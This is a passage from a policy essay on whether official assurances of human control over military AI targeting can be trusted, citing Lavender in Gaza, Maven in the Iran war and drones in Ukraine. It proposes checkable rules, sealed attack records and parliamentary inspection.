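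The strongest independent support concerns what the software does. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, discussed a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the unit had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. This is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the army had a tool that worked like "Where's Daddy?", but could not document when or where the army had used any of these tools.

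The claims about human review have less support. An account in the NZ Herald describes intelligence analysts vetting recommendations before a senior officer adds those that pass to a target bank. That fits the army's version better, although it doesn't establish how long the vetting took for junior militants in October 2023. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts partly agree. In both, software gathers information first and a person gives approval afterwards, but they differ on whether anyone did serious analysis in between.

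Much of what has come out in 2026 relies on the same reporting. In June, Woodcock and Rehak, a lawyer and a computer scientist interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), published a paper arguing that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. At least some of their account of the system comes from journalists. *Naza*, a documentary named after the army's acronym for collateral damage, won a special jury prize at Venice in September. It includes accounts by soldiers who had taken part, but Abraham co-directed it, so this new testimony was not gathered independently of the earlier reporting.

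In August, Israel's military announced its first criminal investigations into troop conduct in the war, according to *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (Frankel and Magdy, 2026). The investigations focus on the deaths of a five-year-old girl and her family and of 15 paramedics, so they do not settle what happened with Lavender.

The Cove, the Australian Army forum, argues that the underlying problem is the same whether officers took 20 seconds or 200, because an army that uses such software on a large scale needs a clear procedure for human authority. The army needs that procedure at either speed, but the time taken matters a great deal to the people on the list, because an officer with only seconds may not notice that a phone has passed to someone else.

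### The war in Iran

American officials made a firmer promise in 2026 than those who spoke of "positive human control" in 2003. In March, Admiral Cooper said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Taken literally, that covers every target, but his statement doesn't specify what those humans would see.

The US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of the war, according to Internetua's Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report. Other press reports describe a Claude model running inside Maven, the targeting software. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, about twice the average pace that the Pentagon's AI chief described in his sworn declaration for the first 96 hours.

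The word "identify" could cover very different kinds of work. The software might have found a launcher in a new satellite image, searched a list of sites that analysts had vetted years before, or ranked that list and matched each site to a weapon. Much of the first day's list may have existed before the software was used, but somebody still had to check that the old information was correct.

The officials' statements, as reported in the news, leave out how many people approved targets, what evidence they saw and how often they refused. Just Security says only that the war shows how AI already automates or advises on parts of the kill chain before and after a weapon is fired. The public evidence is consistent with targets being approved by an officer who had a recent photograph and a lawyer beside her, or by one who had only a name and a set of coordinates.

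The best-known strike on civilians hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February, the first day of the war. Iranian officials reported more than 150 deaths, most of them children. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that officers had relied on out-of-date intelligence about the building, which had once been part of the naval base next door.

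If those preliminary findings are right, the mistake was in the target data. The findings did not attribute it to Maven or Claude. An old database entry could have misled an officer working with a paper map, and it could just as easily have been processed by a language model and presented as a new recommendation. Software might also have exposed the error by comparing the entry with recent pictures. To blame AI for the deaths, investigators would need evidence that a program had nominated the school, raised its priority or hidden a warning.

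In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) said that reports had linked American military AI to serious harm to civilians in Iran. That may be right, but the paper doesn't identify a strike that AI caused. There is good evidence that AI sped up the American campaign. The evidence about what people did when they approved its targets is much weaker than for Patriot, and weaker even than for Lavender, because no group of officers has described the work in comparable detail.

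The Minab case also bears on Cooper's promise. A person may well have made the final decision to attack that building, but if the file they were given described it as part of a naval base, they had no reason to refuse.

### Jamming and the last kilometre in Ukraine

In Gaza and Iran, software mainly affected which targets people approved. In Ukraine, software increasingly takes over flying the drone after a person has approved the target, because the pilot often cannot fly it all the way there.

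Ukrainian officials promise less than the Americans, mainly because of electronic warfare. A small attack drone sends its pilot a video picture and receives his commands by radio. The picture often breaks up near the target, where enemy jammers are closest and hills or buildings block the signal as the drone descends. The pilot then loses control in the few seconds when he needs it most.

Terminal guidance is the simplest remedy for a lost radio link. While the pilot still has a picture, he marks a vehicle on his screen. The software records what that patch of the image looks like, finds it again in each new frame, and steers the drone to keep it in the centre. If the link fails, the drone carries on towards the vehicle he selected.

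The operator can refuse the strike while the drone is in flight and he still has a link to it. Once he loses the link, he cannot change his decision, even if the situation at the target changes. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre. That is short compared with the twenty minutes in the example of the scattered tanks, but long enough for a soldier to climb out with his hands up or for a car to pull in beside the target.

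This remedy stops working if jamming begins farther out, because a pilot who loses his picture three kilometres from the target may never see anything to mark. An army can then use a fibre-optic cable, which limits where the drone can go, or let the drone recognise a target for itself. The second option also allows larger attacks. If each drone needs a trained pilot for the whole flight, an army can use only as many drones at once as it has pilots available. One person could launch ten drones that recognise their own targets, but could not watch ten video pictures properly.

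#### How many, and how well they work

Watling and Reynolds reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Royal United Services Institute, 2025) that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) that autonomous navigation could raise the rate of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That would cut the number of drones needed for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than two.

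This would be a large improvement, and it explains why armies want the technology. But Bondar's figures are estimates, not results from a controlled trial. Units may have tried the new drones on easier targets, and manufacturers have an interest in high figures. A success rate also usually measures how often drones hit what they were aimed at, not how often a drone that chooses its own targets would choose wrongly.

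Terminal guidance was spreading quickly in 2025, but from a small base. In July, Auterion, an American and German company, said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. Ukraine's defence ministry had planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year, so these kits would have equipped fewer than one in a hundred. Other companies sell similar modules, so the total share with terminal guidance was higher, though most drones probably still depended on a pilot to the end of the flight.

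There is much less evidence on drones that select their own targets. Stop Killer Robots says armies are now deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine, while CSIS thinks nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything by itself. Both could be right, because a drone that selects and attacks a target by itself can count as autonomous even if people plan its route and launch it. Neither organisation gives a count of these weapons. The evidence that Russian drones have chosen their own targets still comes from only one side in the war.

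No public inquiry like those into Patriot has examined how these drones fail. Likely failures include the target marker slipping from a tank to a burnt-out wreck as smoke drifts across, and recognition software mistaking a tractor for a gun carriage. When a drone explodes on impact, it often destroys the computer that could have shown which failure occurred. Armies have good figures on how many drones they lose, but probably much worse figures on how often those drones hit the wrong target.

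### Machine, data, pace and rules

These cases went wrong for different reasons, and a more careful person at the screen would have helped in only some of them. One way to separate the causes is to ask what would have saved the victims.

| Cause | Example | What a careful approver could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Patriot's broad criteria classified a Tornado as a missile | Waited for the flight path to change, if the training and rules had encouraged it |
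| Data | A militant's phone passed to his brother; an old record reportedly placed a school inside a naval base | Caught it only with newer evidence from another source |
| Pace | An officer in Gaza said he spent 20 seconds on each target | Caught more mistakes with more time and access to the raw intelligence |
| Rules of engagement | Officers said they could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant | Refused on moral or legal grounds, against what the rules allowed |

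Most of the cases had more than one cause. The Tornado had a broken transponder and an unlucky flight path, and the people who shot it down had a minute to decide under rules that let them fire in self-defence. The Tornado's crew might have lived if any one of these had been different, so it is misleading to blame the shootdown simply on a machine's error or on the people who fired.

The causes can also reinforce one another. In Gaza, a rule change made every junior militant a target. This created a list too long for the old checks, which increased the pace. Demand for still more names led officers to lower the threshold, which would have made the software's mistakes more common. Improving Lavender's accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent would have halved one kind of mistake without changing the order that had made the list so long.

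Blaming the software is convenient for a government that wrote permissive rules, because it can replace the software without admitting that the rules were wrong. Critics of military AI can also overlook the rules if they attribute every death in an AI-assisted campaign to the AI. If the officers' account of the house with ten relatives is true and the man inside was a militant, the software identified him correctly, and an analyst with a whole day to study his file would have reached the same answer. The relatives died because someone had decided beforehand how many people could be killed along with him.

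## How an official assurance could be checked

Outsiders learned what human approval meant for the Patriot batteries because aircraft crashed, and for Israeli targeting in Gaza because six officers talked to a journalist. Somebody should be able to check an assurance without waiting for a disaster or a leak. This is hard, partly for technical reasons and partly because most assurances are too vague to check.

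### Why inspectors can count missiles but not decisions

Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads. Such checks depend on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there are no equivalent measurements for AI systems.

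Inspectors could check compliance with a ban on all armed drones by looking for bomb bays, guns and mounting points under the wings. The physicist Jürgen Altmann thinks too many countries already own such drones to give them up (*Verification Is Possible*, 2024). If a treaty allows armed drones but requires a person to approve each attack, an inspector sees the same aircraft whether or not its owner complies. Kallenborn writes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025) that autonomy might be "just a setting".

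Even if an inspector could read all the software in a Lapwing, the hypothetical drone from earlier, new orders or an update could change how it attacks after she left. She also would not learn from the software whether operators look at the picture before pressing the approve button. Altmann concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack by itself.

Verification is technically difficult, and it also requires states to agree to it. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, so inspections can lapse even for weapons that inspectors know how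 to count.

### Legal reviews

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol requires legal reviews of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, and Russia relies on these reviews. According to Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), a reviewer who doubts that an AI system is predictable can attach conditions to its use. The reviewer might allow it only for defence, only in stable surroundings, or only under direct human control at all times. If a ministry published the last condition, outsiders could hold it to a definite promise.

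Ministries usually keep their weapons reviews secret. More than 170 states belong to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel review new weapons without belonging to it, and the American government treats its reviews as policy, not as a duty under Article 36.

The reviews may also not cover targeting software. Buchan argues that a program like Lavender is a "means" of warfare and needs a review, because it helps officers identify whom to attack even if the officers make the final decision. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review a program that merely recommends targets.

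Lawyers disagree about when a changed system needs a new review. Buchan would require one after a material change, such as modifying network-defence software so that it can attack an enemy's network, but not after engineers make a drone lighter. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. The Cove proposes that its defence department publish a rule on what happens when a supplier retrains or replaces the model behind targeting software. Such a rule seems necessary because a new model can make different mistakes even if the software looks the same to its user.

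However good the review, it assesses a weapon and its intended use. It can't establish who approved a strike last Tuesday.

### Tests before fielding

Tests can show how often a weapon picks the wrong target under test conditions, but they need many trials to show much. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle once in every hundred attempts still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a mistake. A perfect score in 300 trials is therefore compatible with 100 wrong attacks in the first 10,000.

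War also differs from a test range. Buchan mentions that an enemy could alter a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military vehicle, and that a system that learns in service may acquire behaviour no tester saw. REAIM (2026), the latest text from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, sensibly encourages states to associate each system with the uses for which they have tested it. A ministry that did this could not rely on trials in an empty desert to justify using the Lapwing in a town.

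Testers can also show the approving officers wrong recommendations and count how many they reject. This measures the human contribution more directly than any inspection of the drone. The officers will know they are in an exercise, so they will probably reject more wrong recommendations than they would in real operations.

### Protecting an approved setting

Several proposals are meant to stop an army from changing the software after an inspection. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested inspecting only the parts of a drone that control the use of force, to confirm that AI cannot command them. Inspectors would then take a digital fingerprint of the code in those parts so that they could detect later changes. This would expose less than a full inspection, but CSET says researchers still have to establish whether the methods are practical.

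*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that records the exact state of each military AI system and ties its legal review to that state. If someone changed the model, the next check would detect the change, and the authority to use the system could lapse or narrow. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Its worked example is a search-and-rescue drone that returns its records when it reconnects, but an attack drone that explodes on its target never reconnects to return them.

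*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that secure chips might let states prove to each other that their drones are configured to require a human in the loop "in some sense". The qualification matters because a chip could prove that no attack happens until someone presses a button, even if that person simply presses it whenever a light comes on.

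### Sealed records of each attack

Altmann's alternative is to check attacks afterwards. He and the physicist Mark Gubrud first set out the idea in a working paper for a campaign group of scientists (Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*). It works like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of her hands on the controls, her commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon separately records when it fired.
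2. A computer runs each record through a hash function, which produces a short code. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. The army keeps the records. An international body collects only the codes and the times.
4. Months later, the body picks some attacks, at random or because something looked suspicious, and asks for the full records.
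5. It runs them through the same function. If the codes match, nobody has altered the records since the attack.

The times alone can show that a command did not cause a shot. If the console logged the operator's command at 14:02:10, the command could have caused a shot at 14:02:13 but not one at 14:02:08.

A record like this could show that an approval took only twenty seconds or came before the picture had loaded, but it cannot show whether the operator was thinking. Gubrud and Altmann also concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command, although they would make operators and commanders carry physical keys without which the weapon would not work. A matching code proves only that the record has not changed since somebody sealed it, so an army could stage the original record and still pass the check.

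The scheme works better for large drones that return to base than for the small ones that now dominate the war in Ukraine. Altmann would have a drone that destroys itself send its data to the control station just before the attack. If jamming cuts the link a kilometre from the target, the record ends there. It would show that the operator had marked a tank, but not that the drone then lost the tank behind smoke and locked onto a tractor. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. That is plausible for an aircraft worth millions, but less so for millions of cheap drones that inspectors would have to register.

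A preserved record would settle some disputes even without an international body. Wan and colleagues repeat a Military Times finding that the Maven system had processed the outdated data behind the strike on the school in Minab. The preliminary military findings did not include this link. A saved copy of what the approver saw, with the source of each item, could show whether the Military Times finding is right.

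Governments have so far agreed to little of this. The Geneva report of September 2026 includes no call for the effects of autonomous weapons to be traceable, although Human Rights Watch had urged states in January to restore that wording. REAIM's text recommends audit trails, digital forensics and clear investigation procedures, but does not require them. The record-keeping rule in the US Senate's bill would go further by binding the Pentagon.

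### Wreckage

Captured drones give outsiders evidence that the owner did not choose to release. Kallenborn thinks the absence of certain components would be quite strong evidence. A drone with no means of receiving commands must have operated without a pilot, and one without a specialised AI chip probably could not have selected targets by itself. Finding either component is much weaker evidence. A drone may use such a chip only to navigate or to home in on a target that a person chose, so the chip in Russia's V2U does not show whether the drone selects its own targets.

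Flight logs and stored video can help investigators check whether a person was in the loop, but military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Kallenborn also suggests watching how drones behave, since human pilots would struggle to react very fast or to make hundreds of drones adapt to events at once. A large number of drones alone proves little, because an army can program hundreds of them to follow fixed routes.

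Investigators can use wreckage to disprove some assurances, but they can hardly confirm one that way, because a working manual mode in a crashed drone isn't evidence about the drones that didn't crash.

### Parliaments and courts

An inquiry with legal powers can uncover orders and habits that a technician could not find by examining a drone. It can ask an officer how long she usually looked at the screen, and ask her commander what happened to people who refused too many targets. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown had both physical evidence and testimony, and each would have been less informative without the other.

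Inquiries come late, however, and usually begin with deaths that someone already suspects were a mistake. If software wrongly marks a man as a militant and the army records him as one, nothing may prompt an inquiry. Governments can also withhold documents as secret. An inspector who examines a random sample of strikes every few months would catch some cases that never lead to an inquiry. She could work for parliament in private.

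### Secrecy and an enemy's gain

Armies object that records of attacks reveal how well their sensors work, how their crews operate and what their rules permit. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that states are unlikely to admit the flaws in their AI to rivals, who could exploit them. These are good reasons not to publish the records, but weaker reasons not to keep them. According to Altmann, armed forces already routinely record remote-controlled attacks.

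He responds to the secrecy concern by saying that the codes reveal nothing and that the full records stay at home until they no longer matter to the fighting. He expects the delay to be months, and probably not much more than a year. That may be too short. The war in Ukraine has lasted more than four years, and footage from its first year could still help an enemy who faces the same drone. A longer delay would address this, but a false assurance would also go undetected for longer.

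The other common objection is that honest states would bind themselves while their enemies cheated. An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that AI regulation would probably disadvantage the United States more than China, which it accuses of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. The worry is reasonable, and sealed records would not remove it, because a cheating state could use drones it had never registered. But the objection applies to treaties that limit what an army may do. It does not apply when an army keeps records for its own parliament, because the army gives up no weapons and reveals nothing to China.

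States could also start with less sensitive exchanges. Under an agreement called the Vienna Document, European and other states exchange information about their forces and observe one another's exercises. Miotto doubts that these states will extend it to AI soon, but suggests voluntary exchanges modelled on it, covering doctrine, spending and equipment instead of software. REAIM encourages states to share their methods for legal reviews "where consistent with national security". Such exchanges would let a government compare Russia's written rules with Britain's, but would not show whether crews follow them. Altmann thinks sealed records could also be useful before any treaty, if both sides trusted an intermediary to hold the codes.

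Buyers have more immediate leverage, because a seller may show a customer who can cancel the order what it would refuse to show a rival. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) cites a count of 167 drone systems with autonomous features that the African Union and nineteen African countries acquired between 2000 and 2024, often without being able to test what the sellers told them. It proposes that contracts require suppliers to declare autonomous functions, report incidents and allow checks at delivery and after each update. Regional assessors could carry out these checks for several countries.

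### Six questions to ask

All of these methods need a definite claim to test. An official who gives an assurance should be able to answer six questions.

- **Which step of the attack does a person decide?** It could be identifying the target, choosing it, approving the strike, releasing the weapon or calling it off. The Cove proposes a grid with a separate rule for each combination of step, speed and role of the AI.
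- **Which weapons does the promise cover?** The answer should name them, and specify whether it includes ordinary bombs dropped on targets that software nominated.
- **What counts as approval?** Gubrud and Altmann asked of the American definition whether an operator has to move a cursor over the target or can just say "Go". It also matters whether one approval covers a single vehicle or a group, and whether silence counts.
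- **What time and information does the approver have?** The Cove would have a legal officer ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". Gubrud and Altmann would forbid the commander to rely on machine recognition or processed data at all, which would rule out most shots at aircraft beyond visual range. Evidence from a second source is a more workable demand.
- **Who may waive the rule?** The answer should include for how long, which the American directive leaves open, and who has to be told.
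- **What record does the army keep, and who can read it?** The Cove suggests naming the model, its confidence score, the evidence that people used to verify the target, and any doubts about the training data.

### One statement, rewritten

Suppose a defence ministry that owns Lapwings issues this statement:

> Our armed forces use artificial intelligence responsibly. A human always remains in the loop, and commanders retain meaningful control over the use of lethal force.

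"Always" sounds strict, but the statement does not identify the human, the step or the weapons. It sets no minimum for time or information. It mentions no exceptions, which could mean that there are none or that the ministry left them out. All four of the governments that bought the Lapwing earlier could issue it, including the one that always uses automatic mode, by arguing that the officer who launches the drone is in the loop. Here is a version that answers the six questions:

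> From 1 March 2027, before a Lapwing attacks anything on land, an officer of at least captain's rank must approve that specific vehicle or building. The same rule applies to any other weapon we use against a target nominated by software. The officer must have at least three minutes to decide, a picture less than ten minutes old at the moment of approval, and evidence from a source the software did not use. If a Lapwing loses its radio link after approval, it may continue towards the approved target for sixty seconds, and must then abort. Only a brigade commander may suspend these rules, in writing and for no more than twelve hours. We report every suspension to parliament's defence committee within thirty days. For each attack, we keep the screen recording, the approver's name, the software version and the flight log for ten years. A parliamentary inspector may read any of these records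 and checks a random sample every three months.

Each promise could now turn out to be false:

| Promise | Evidence that would disprove it |
|---|---|
| An officer approves each target | A log showing automatic mode on a night with no suspension |
| Three minutes and a second source | A recording of an approval after 20 seconds, or a file with nothing in it but the software's own data |
| Sixty seconds without a link | A captured drone whose log shows an attack four minutes after the link failed |
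| Only a brigade commander may suspend the rules | A battalion order permitting automatic mode |
| A record of every attack | A strike that witnesses and wreckage confirm but the army's files do not contain |

Arithmetic could also disprove the statement. At three minutes a target, five officers on duty around the clock can approve at most 2,400 targets a day. If the ministry announced 3,000 such strikes in a day with that staff, outsiders could tell without access to secret files that it had broken its rule.

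Under the statement, the officer could still let the three minutes pass and approve everything without thinking. The inspector could test for this by adding wrong targets to exercises and counting how many the officers reject, then report the count to the committee.

The ministry might object that an enemy who knew about the three-minute minimum would move his launchers every two minutes. In that case, it could give the committee the exact figure in private and publish only that a minimum exists. If the ministry finds that its crews can manage only ten seconds, it should say so in the statement and let parliament decide whether that is enough.
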